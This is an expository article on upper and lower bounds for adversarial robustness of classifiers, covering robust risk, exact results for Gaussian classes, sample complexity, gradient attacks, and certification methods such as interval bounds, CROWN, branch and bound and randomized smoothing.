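# Upper and lower bounds on achievable adversarial robustness

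## Robust risk, the min-max problem and the two kinds of bound

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. A classifier is any rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "ship". Image classifiers are usually neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network return the wrong label. Most work on the problem tries to train networks that resist such changes. A smaller body of work asks how low an error rate any classifier could reach, given the data and what the attacker may do. Mathematicians can rarely compute this minimum exactly, but they can place it between a lower bound, which holds for every classifier, and an upper bound, which comes from checking the worst case of a particular classifier.

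### Definitions

We begin with classification without an attacker. Examples are pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label, drawn from some distribution P. A hard classifier outputs one label. A soft classifier f outputs a probability f_i(x) for each label i, with the probabilities summing to one. The 0-1 loss on an example is 1 − f_y(x), one minus the probability given to the true label. For a hard classifier, this is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) treats a soft classifier as a hard one that picks its label at random with those probabilities, so the 0-1 loss is its chance of error. Networks normally train on the cross-entropy loss, −log f_y(x), which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

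A classifier's risk is its average loss over P. The Bayes error is the smallest error rate that any classifier can reach without an adversary. It is above zero when the classes overlap, meaning that the same input can appear with different labels.

Now add the adversary. The threat model is the rule that says which changes the adversary may make, and it is usually a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) together with a budget ε, the largest change allowed to one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both as part of the specification of robustness. The ℓ∞ norm permits many tiny changes at once, one to each pixel, while the ℓ2 norm limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. A robustness figure without its norm and budget means very little. The robust risk of a classifier f is

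R_ε(f) = E[ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), y) ].

Read it from the inside out: take an example, let the adversary study the classifier and choose the worst allowed x′, note the loss there, and average over the data. The optimal robust risk is the smallest value this can take:

R*(ε) = min over f of R_ε(f).

Here f ranges over all measurable classifiers, meaning every rule regular enough for averages to be defined, not just networks of a fixed size. With the 0-1 loss, R*(0) is the Bayes error. R*(ε) never decreases as ε grows, because an adversary with a larger budget can still use every perturbation that a smaller budget allowed.

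In these formulas the adversary moves x but the label y stays fixed. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, contrast this with an alternative definition that uses the true label at the new point x′. A classifier that reproduces the true labelling has zero risk at any budget under the alternative definition, but may have positive risk under the one used here. For example, if a cat picture lies within ε of a dog picture, the adversary can change the cat picture into the dog picture, and a classifier that answers "dog" is counted as wrong because the label is still "cat". R*(ε) may therefore be positive because differently labelled inputs lie too close together for the budget, not because of any defect in the classifier.

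The inner maximum also creates a technical problem, because it thickens a set by ε and the result can fall outside the Borel sets, the standard family to which a distribution assigns probabilities. Using a larger family of measurable sets fixes this, and the problem does not arise on a finite dataset. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) covers the issue in detail.

### Adversarial training and its two inexact steps

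Adversarial training tries to solve the min-max problem directly. It restricts f to networks of one architecture and alternates two steps. First, with the weights fixed, an attack searches near each training example for an x′ with high loss. Then gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss at those x′.

Neither step is exact. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the inner maximisation as non-concave and the outer minimisation as non-convex. The search for x′ can therefore stop at a local maximum, and the search for weights can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

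The inner problem is also formally hard. Checking the robustness of a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) cites this result from the Reluplex paper. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even for networks with a single input and layers four units wide, deciding whether the output stays at or above 1/2 on the whole interval from 0 to 1 is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. For the outer problem, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) point out in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* that minimising the plain 0-1 error on a training set is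 already NP-hard in general, which is why training uses a more convenient surrogate loss.

Adversarial training is still useful. Madry and colleagues found that the local peaks of the inner problem were surprisingly well behaved, and their networks resisted a wide range of attacks. They also observed that a small robust loss guarantees that no allowed attack fools the network. But this guarantee requires the true maximum loss, and the largest loss an attack finds may be smaller.

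If a long training run ends with a network that errs on half of the attacked images, the training may have missed a better network, or no better classifier may exist. We cannot tell which from the run alone. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, take the usual approach of replacing the family of networks with the set of all measurable soft classifiers, which is far larger but much easier to analyse.

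### Trapping the optimum

R*(ε) is a minimum over all classifiers, so any classifier g has R_ε(g) ≥ R*(ε). If someone proves that R_ε(g) is at most U, by certifying for enough of the examples that no allowed change alters g's output, then U is also an upper bound on R*(ε).

For the lower side, make the adversary commit first. Fix a strategy, meaning a rule (possibly a random one) that moves each example to some x′ within ε and does not depend on the classifier. This turns P into a new distribution Q of altered inputs with their old labels. Write Bayes(Q) for the smallest risk that any classifier can reach on Q. Then for every f,

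R_ε(f) ≥ E_Q[ loss(f(x′), y) ] ≥ Bayes(Q).

The first inequality holds because the worst allowed point is at least as bad as the point the strategy chose, and the second is the definition of Bayes(Q). Since f has dropped out of the right-hand side, the bound applies to the best classifier too, and the two sides join up:

Bayes(Q) ≤ R*(ε) ≤ R_ε(g) ≤ U.

Any strategy for the adversary gives a valid lower bound on robust risk, and the most damaging strategy gives the tightest one. This follows from weak duality, the fact that a player does at least as well moving second, after seeing the opponent's choice, as moving first. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) applies the argument to two Gaussian classes. The adversary shifts each class by a fixed amount towards the other, and no classifier can have a robust error below the Bayes error of the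 shifted pair.

Weak duality alone does not guarantee that the best lower bound equals the optimum, but the two are equal in several settings. Pydi and Jog proved equality for two classes under the 0-1 loss, and Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to a broad family of surrogate losses. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved it for any number of classes and any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, provided that the classifier may randomise. In these settings, a loose lower bound can always be tightened by choosing a better strategy.

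In a toy problem from Meunier and colleagues, inputs are numbers on a line and an adversary can move each one by at most 1. Half of the examples are labeled "minus" and sit at 0. The other half are labeled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and +1. Let f₁ answer "plus" only to the left of −1/2. Without an adversary, it errs on the plus examples at +1, a quarter of the data. With one, it errs on everything: the minus examples move to −1, the plus examples at −1 move to 0, and those at +1 stay put. Its mirror image f₂, which answers "plus" only to the right of 1/2, does just as badly. Tossing a coin between f₁ and f₂ lowers the robust risk from 1 to 3/4, because moving a minus example left or right now causes an error only half the time.

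The optimum is even lower if every classifier is allowed. If the adversary moves all the plus examples to 0, every input is identical and half of them carry each label, so the Bayes error is 1/2, which is a lower bound on the robust risk. The classifier that always answers "minus" gives a matching upper bound, because no perturbation can change its answer and it is wrong on exactly the plus half. Hence R*(1) = 1/2.

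The attack on f₁, by contrast, left the minus examples at −1 and the plus examples at 0 and +1. Another classifier could separate these perfectly, so the Bayes error of the altered data is 0. The attack shows that f₁ has a robust risk of 1, but it gives only the trivial lower bound of 0 on the optimal robust risk. Similarly, a successful attack on a real network gives a lower bound only on that network's robust risk, however much damage it does.

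### Which way a change moves the value

Real data seldom allow such a simple calculation, so researchers usually solve an easier problem instead. Two kinds of change to the original problem keep a lower bound valid.

One way to get a lower bound is to enlarge the set of classifiers. Adding candidates can't increase the minimum, and in the toy problem it reduced the minimum from 1 to 3/4 to 1/2. The soft classifiers include all hard classifiers and all networks of any fixed architecture, so the optimum over soft classifiers is a lower bound for each of these subsets. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses this approach for a wide range of losses, including cross-entropy.

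The other is to weaken the adversary by shrinking its budget, forbidding some of its moves, or giving the classifier a hint. Dai and colleagues study a game in which each altered input arrives with a list of m labels, one of them true. When m = 1, the list reveals the true label and the optimal loss is 0; when m equals the number of classes, the list adds no information and the game is the original one. The optimal loss never decreases as m grows, so a solution for m = 2 or 3 gives a valid lower bound for the original game with much less computation. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) similarly reduces computation by ignoring attacks that merge more than a few classes at one point.

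The opposite changes, fewer classifiers or a stronger adversary, raise the value. They can yield upper bounds on the original optimum, but a lower bound for the changed problem may be false for the original. This mistake is easy to make when two adversaries look alike. Suppose ε limits the average move instead of every move. Pydi and Jog show that this adversary is at least as strong, and a variant of one of their examples shows that it can be strictly stronger. Suppose two classes are equally likely, one uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the other entirely at 0, and ε = 1/4. If every move must respect the budget, the optimal robust risk is 1/4. A classifier achieves this by labeling everything up to 1/4 as the second class, because the adversary can then cause errors only on members of the first class that lie below 1/2. If only the average move must respect the budget, the adversary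 can spread both classes evenly over the interval from 0 to 1/2, so no classifier can achieve a risk below 1/2.

The table sets out what each tool bounds, on the understanding that data, loss and threat model are the same throughout.

| Tool | Robust risk of a network | Optimal robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on one network | Lower bound, for that network only | No information |
| Certificates for one network | Upper bound, for that network only | Upper bound |
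| Lower bound over all classifiers | Lower bound, for every network | Lower bound |
| Optimum computed on a sample | Lower bound for every network on that same sample | Exact for the sample; an estimate for the population, and on average too low |

A failed attack has no row because it proves nothing: a better search might have succeeded.

### What the bounds are for

Researchers use lower bounds to judge a training method without waiting for a better one. Dai and colleagues looked up the best certified networks on a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The lowest 0-1 loss was 0.6 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 and 0.8 at a budget of 2.0. The lowest possible loss on the dataset was 0 at both budgets, so closeness between images of different classes in the dataset did not keep the networks from doing better.

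The bounds also help with choosing ε. Training with a larger ε makes a model more robust but less accurate on unaltered inputs, and trying several values takes several computationally intensive training runs. García Trillos and colleagues propose computing the optimal risk at each ε beforehand, which requires no training and shows where the task itself starts to become impossible.

If an adversary can move each input by up to ε, it can move two inputs no more than 2ε apart to the same point. As Pydi and Jog note, a robust risk of zero is therefore possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. Their 2019 paper also covers the case in which the adversary can pair off two equally likely classes completely, with no pair more than 2ε apart. No classifier can then do better than a coin toss, so a larger network or longer training would not help.

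## Two Gaussian classes, where the bounds meet

The lower and upper bounds meet in one well-studied case, where each class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the optimal robust risk for this case from a general theorem about two classes. The Gaussian case needs only a short argument, and small examples can be worked out by hand.

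The label y is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Given y, the input x has the distribution N(yμ, Σ), so the two classes have means μ and −μ and share the covariance matrix Σ. The adversary may add any vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε to x, in a norm that we leave open for now.

In this section, Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, not the altered distribution Q of the previous section. The norm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is the length of v measured in standard deviations of the data, and it equals the ordinary Euclidean length when Σ is the identity matrix I. Without an adversary, the best classifier computes the score wᵀx with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ and outputs its sign. The error of this classifier, called the Bayes error, is Q(‖μ‖_Σ).

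### The bound from each side

As in the previous section, the lower bound comes from shifting each class towards the other. The adversary subtracts z from every positive example and adds it to every negative one, so the means become μ − z and −(μ − z) and the bound is Q(‖μ − z‖_Σ). The best z brings the two means as close together as the budget permits:

α* = min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of ‖μ − z‖_Σ, and therefore R*(ε) ≥ Q(α*).

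For the upper bound, take any linear classifier, which answers with the sign of wᵀx. On a positive example the adversary wants the score as low as possible, and it can lower the score by exactly ε‖w‖_*. Here ‖w‖_* is the dual norm, the largest value of wᵀz when ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Against an ℓ∞ adversary it is the sum of the absolute weights, and against an ℓ2 adversary it is the Euclidean length of w. The score itself is Gaussian, with mean wᵀμ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), so the robust risk of the classifier is

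R_ε(w) = Q( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖_*) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

The inner maximum, which is so hard to compute for a neural network, is a single subtraction here.

To see that the two sides meet, let z* be the best shift and choose w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), the weights that would be optimal for the shifted classes. Because z* is the allowed point closest to μ, no other allowed z gives a larger value of wᵀz. (If one did, moving a little from z* towards it would bring us closer to μ.) Hence ε‖w‖_* = wᵀz*. The numerator becomes wᵀ(μ − z*) = α*², the denominator is α*, and the robust risk of this classifier is Q(α*). It equals the lower bound, so

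R*(ε) = Q(α*).

If the budget is large enough for a shift by μ, the adversary can make the two class distributions coincide. Then α* = 0 and the optimal error is 1/2.

The formula covers all measurable classifiers, although the proof only ever examines linear ones.

### A worked example

In an example with two features, μ = (2, 0.5) and Σ = I. An ℓ∞ adversary can change each feature by up to ε = 0.5. The first feature separates the classes well and the second only weakly. The Bayes error is Q(√4.25) = Q(2.06), about 0.020.

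Suppose the adversary shifts only the first feature, so z = (0.5, 0). The means move to ±(1.5, 0.5), which are 1.58 from the origin, so the lower bound is Q(1.58) ≈ 0.057. The classifier that is best without an adversary, with weights (2, 0.5), gives an upper bound. Its robust risk is Q((4.25 − 0.5 × 2.5)/2.06) = Q(1.46) ≈ 0.073. The optimal robust risk is therefore between 0.057 and 0.073.

Both can be improved. When Σ = I, the best ℓ∞ shift moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. This gives z* = (0.5, 0.5) and leaves means of ±(1.5, 0), so α* = 1.5 and the lower bound rises to Q(1.5) ≈ 0.067. The matching classifier has weights proportional to (1, 0), and its robust risk is Q(2 − 0.5), which equals the lower bound. It ignores the second feature because the adversary can remove the small difference between the class means there.

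The same arithmetic works at other budgets:

| Budget ε | Optimal robust risk | Robust risk of the classifier that is best at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.404 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.642 |

At ε = 2, the ordinary classifier does worse than random guessing because it still puts weight on a feature that the adversary can push well past zero.

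The damage an adversary does depends heavily on how the difference between the classes is spread over the features. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* compares two models with Σ = I and the same Bayes error, Q(6), or about one in a billion. In the first model, all d features have the same mean, 6/√d. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0. Against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 6/√d, the optimal robust risk is 1/2 in the first model and Q(6 − 6/√d) in the second. With 10,000 features, ε is only 0.06, but no classifier can beat chance under attack in the first model, while the optimal robust risk in the second stays below two in a billion.

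### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the worked example, no classifier minimizes both the error on unaltered inputs and the robust error. The optimal robust classifier has an error of Q(2) ≈ 0.023 on unaltered inputs, compared with 0.020 for the optimal ordinary classifier. It loses 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on these inputs and gains about 0.6 points of robust accuracy.

The conflict arises because the adversary's norm doesn't match the geometry of the data. The ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ and the robust one has weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), which point in the same direction only if z* is a multiple of μ. If the adversary's norm is ‖·‖_Σ, as with an ℓ2 adversary and Σ = I, the shortest way to bring the means together is along μ. Then α* = ‖μ‖_Σ − ε, and Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the same classifier is optimal at every budget. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every coordinate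 at once, so its best shift generally differs in direction from μ and removes the weak features first.

A mismatch of norms does not always produce a conflict. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) derives exactly when one classifier is best both with and without an ℓ∞ adversary, assuming equally likely classes. If Σ is diagonal, all the non-zero coordinates of μ must have the same absolute value, which must be at least ε. For ε ≤ 2, a mean of (2, 2) meets this condition, but (2, 0.5) does not. The paper calls such symmetry "unimaginable" in practice, so some conflict is the normal case.

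They also found that the loss of ordinary accuracy is small, growing at most like ε² for small budgets. This is because a small budget tilts the classifier only slightly, and the ordinary error is flat around its minimum. In the worked example, their bounds put the loss between 0.001 and 0.007, and the true loss is 0.003. If a network loses ten points of ordinary accuracy through adversarial training, the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in a problem like this one.

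Unequal classes create a second kind of conflict, even when the norms match. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies the ℓ2 adversary with Σ = I when the positive class has probability π. The optimal robust classifier still projects the input onto μ, but its threshold favours the larger class more than the ordinary classifier's does. In one of the paper's settings, with ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary classifier has an error of 0.112 without an adversary and 0.208 with one, while the robust classifier has errors of 0.137 and 0.186. Always answering "negative" would give an error of 0.2 in both cases, which is lower than the ordinary classifier's error under attack.

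The proof for unequal classes is also different. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary moves outwards by ε. Dobriban and colleagues used this fact to show that, for any classifier, some linear classifier does no worse on either risk.

### Learning from n examples

So far we have assumed that μ and Σ are known. In practice a learner has to estimate them from data, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that an adversary can greatly increase the amount of data needed. In the paper's model, the mean has length about √d in d dimensions, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which is at most of order d^(1/4). A single labelled example (x, y) is then enough for ordinary accuracy. The linear classifier with weights yx has, with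 high probability, an error of at most 1%.

Against an ℓ∞ adversary with a fixed budget ε of up to 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a linear classifier whose weight vector is the average of yx over n examples has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. They also proved that, when the mean is drawn from N(0, I), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2 if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. The two bounds on n differ by a factor of log d, up to constants.

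The lower bound uses the shifting argument again. After n examples, the learner has a best estimate of the mean, and the next example comes from a Gaussian centred on that estimate or on its negative. If every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε in magnitude, the adversary can shift both Gaussians to the origin, and the learner can only guess. The bound counts only these cases, leaving out errors the adversary causes by moving the classes closer together without making them coincide.

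Bhagoji and colleagues removed the gap by applying the exact Gaussian formula to the same situation. Rescale the inputs so that the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and let μ have the prior distribution N(0, I/m). (The 2018 model has m = σ², and its budget shrinks by a factor σ.) After n examples, the estimate μ̂ is distributed as N(0, n/(m(m+n)) · I), and the smallest average robust risk that any learning rule can reach is

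E[ Q( α*(μ̂) / s ) ], with s² = 1 + 1/(m+n),

where α*(μ̂) is the earlier minimum with μ̂ in place of μ. The term 1/(m+n) accounts for the learner's remaining uncertainty about μ. Bhagoji and colleagues leave it out, which hardly matters when m + n is large.

The formula also gives the best learning rule. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the learner should shrink each coordinate of μ̂ towards zero by ε and use the results as weights. For a fixed budget and large d, this rule needs a number of examples of order ε²√d / log d, in line with the 2018 lower bound. Plain averaging needs more data than this. With so few examples, most coordinates of the estimate are smaller than ε, and averaging gives all of them some weight, which the adversary exploits. The shrinking rule keeps only the few large coordinates, and in high dimensions there are enough of those to classify well. However, the exact result is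 an average over the Gaussian prior, whereas the 2018 upper bound holds for every mean of length √d.

For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25 in the original units. After one example, the ordinary error is below 0.0001, but the robust risk is about 0.53 with plain averaging and 0.14 with the best rule. After two examples, the robust risks fall to about 0.077 and 0.012. If the learner knew μ, the robust risk would be practically zero. These are therefore lower bounds on the robust risk a learner can achieve with n examples, and they do not rule out the existence of a good robust classifier.

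Averaging has another flaw that more data can't fix. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* notes that with Σ = I the average converges to μ, which gives the classifier that is best without an adversary. In the worked example above, its robust risk would converge to 0.073 instead of the optimal 0.067. The paper proposes estimating μ and Σ, using those estimates to solve for the best shift z*, and computing the weights from the result. The excess risk then falls in proportion to d/n, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Ordinary classification between classes that are α* from the origin has the same rate. The adversary raises the error mainly by bringing the classes closer together, and it doesn't slow learning beyond that.

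Because the optimal robust risk is known exactly, the model can also be used to check how close a training method comes to it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer trained on many Gaussian problems that differ by a rotation. The network then receives labelled, unaltered examples of a new problem and must classify an altered input without further training. Kumano proves that with adversarial training, a deep enough network approaches the optimal robust risk as the number of examples grows. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data.

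### What does not carry over to images

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so there is no μ or Σ to put into Q(α*). Other parts of the Gaussian analysis depend on the shape of the classes.

Shifting every point in a class by the same vector is the best attack here because the two Gaussians differ only in their means. The distribution of ship images is not a shifted copy of the distribution of frog images, so a good lower bound for images requires choosing a separate shift for each image.

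Gaussian classes also overlap everywhere, so the Bayes error is positive and the optimal robust risk rises as soon as ε exceeds zero. The classes in standard image benchmarks, however, seem to lie far enough apart for a single classifier to be both accurate and robust, according to evidence from 2020 cited by Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues. If so, the conflict described above cannot explain the accuracy networks lose in adversarial training on those benchmarks.

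Linear classifiers are also no longer the best choice in a second model studied by Schmidt and colleagues, in which every feature is either +1 or −1 and each class tends to agree with one of two opposite patterns. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust as well. Robustness therefore requires much less data in this model than in the Gaussian one, although one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in both.

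Their experiments on images fit this pattern. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the same step made no significant difference. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. Too little training data is a plausible reason for the poor test results under attack, although the Gaussian theorem does not prove this for photographs.

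Dobriban and colleagues placed three Gaussians in a row, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Without an adversary, the best classifier gives the middle class an interval, but with an adversary it can be better never to predict the middle class, because the adversary can push points across either end of that interval. A small change in the budget or the class probabilities can make the optimal classifier switch abruptly between these two forms, which never happens with two Gaussian classes.

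*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) extends one finding to two classes with general densities that cross cleanly at the ordinary optimal boundary. Within any bounded region, the optimal robust classifier differs from the ordinary one only within a distance of order ε from that boundary if the boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. The rate does not depend on the number of dimensions, although the constant in front of it can.

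## One trained network, bracketed by attacks and certificates

Unlike a linear classifier on Gaussian data, a neural network has no simple formula for its robust risk. But we can bound the robust risk of one fixed network above and below by testing it image by image.

Suppose we have 1,000 test images. An attack succeeds on 420 of them, including every image the network already gets wrong, since the adversary may leave an image unchanged. A verifier, a program that looks for certificates, proves that the network classifies another 510 correctly under every change within the budget. It runs out of time on the last 70. If all 70 are robust, the robust error on the 1,000 images is 42%, and if none are, it is 49%. Papers usually report these numbers as accuracies, here 58% under attack and 51% certified.

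The 1,000 images are a sample, so both bounds also have sampling error, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points near these values. Widening the interval by roughly two standard errors at each end puts the robust risk on the whole population between about 39% and 52%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, the interval would widen by only about one point at each end.

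This calculation is only valid if nobody used the test images to choose the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that researchers commonly pick the training settings that score best on the test set. When Kaulen et al. picked settings using held-out training images instead, their CIFAR-10 networks did consistently worse on the test set. Published accuracies are still correct for the test images, but somewhat too high as estimates for new ones.

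### Attacks and the lower end

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues used for adversarial training. It starts at the image or at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it moves every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. It repeats this tens of times, often from several starting points.

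PGD can fail to find a damaging change even when one exists. It may get stuck at a local peak, its step size may be wrong, or the gradient may give it no direction to follow. For example, if a network begins by rounding every pixel to black or white, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD leaves the image where it started.

Many defences owed their good results to failures like these. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring pattern in which a new defence withstands known attacks, then fails against a stronger or merely better-tuned one. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on making gradients uninformative. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

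Researchers now mostly measure robustness with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the nearest point where the network's answer changes, and one searches at random without gradients. AutoAttack doesn't need tuning by hand, so a badly chosen setting is less likely to make a defence look stronger than it is. A different attack may still break an image that survives all four.

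### Intervals through a small network

For the upper end we need a proof about every allowed input at once. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) − 0.35

The margin is the true class's score minus the other class's score, so the network classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 0.45. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to 0.2, so x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6.

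Near the starting point the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.35. PGD therefore lowers x₂ to 0.2, where the margin is 0.05, and gets no further. The attack has failed, but a point with a lower margin might exist elsewhere in the box.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to check that needs the least computation. It computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W, IBP passes the centres of the ranges through as it would an ordinary input and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of W. Here z₁ has centre 1.0 and half-width 0.4, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Similarly, z₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and raises the lower end of the second to 0. The margin is then at least 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.35 = −0.35.

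A negative bound does not show whether an attack can succeed. IBP combined the smallest value of the first unit, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 0.8, but x₁ cannot take both values at once. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* that the method assumes the worst cases of all earlier layers can occur together. In a deep network, the error from this assumption builds up from layer to layer.

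### Linear relaxation

Verifiers of the CROWN family keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs, so that opposing effects can cancel. The first unit is always positive here, so its ReLU does nothing and can be dropped. The second can be on or off. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.6, its ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points:

max(0, z₂) ≤ 0.75 z₂ + 0.15

Putting this line into the margin gives

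margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 0.35 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is −0.05. This is much better than −0.35 but still not a proof. When a ReLU enters the margin with a plus sign, the verifier needs a line below it instead. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and the α-CROWN variant adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as high as possible.

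### Branch and bound, and exact verification

The remaining slack comes from not knowing whether the second unit is on or off, so we can treat the two cases separately. If it is on, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. If it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so the input is certified. The attack had already reached a margin of 0.05, so 0.05 is the exact minimum.

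This procedure, called branch and bound, splits the problem into cases, computes a linear bound for each, and splits again any case whose bound is still negative. It can also split the inputs instead of the units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this version, which divides the box of allowed inputs into smaller boxes and takes the lowest of their bounds as the certificate.

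Mixed-integer programming reaches the exact answer by a related route. It gives each uncertain ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the input z of the unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, four inequalities tie its output h to the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and δ = 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin subject to these constraints.

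Both methods are complete, meaning that with unlimited time they end in either a proof or a counterexample. But k uncertain units can produce up to 2^k cases, so some images stay undecided. Researchers commonly allow about 1,000 seconds per image, though much of that time makes little difference. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, the total time for one training method fell from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which networks came out best.

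α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines all of these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it computes linear bounds on graphics processors, refines them by branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. They also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their calculations, which can change the result for an input very close to the decision boundary. Rounding may matter at a margin of 0.0000001, but not at 0.05.

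### Certificates from smoothness and from noise

One can build a network so that certificates take almost no extra computation, instead of analysing it once it is finished. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance moves the vector of class scores by at most L times that distance. Suppose L = 1, distances are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4. The score vector has to move by at least 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 to make them equal, so no change to the image smaller than 0.35 can alter the answer. Brau and colleagues explain that this certificate requires only one run of the network.

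Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but this bound is usually far too large, so the certified distance is tiny. Researchers therefore constrain every layer's constant to 1 and train the network to produce large margins.

Randomized smoothing works with any base network. It defines a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the most frequent answer. Let p be the probability that the base network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If an adversary shifts the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. For a given p, the worst possible arrangement is the one in which the copies with the winning answer fill a half-space and the shift points straight out of it. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),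 where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the answer cannot change, as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

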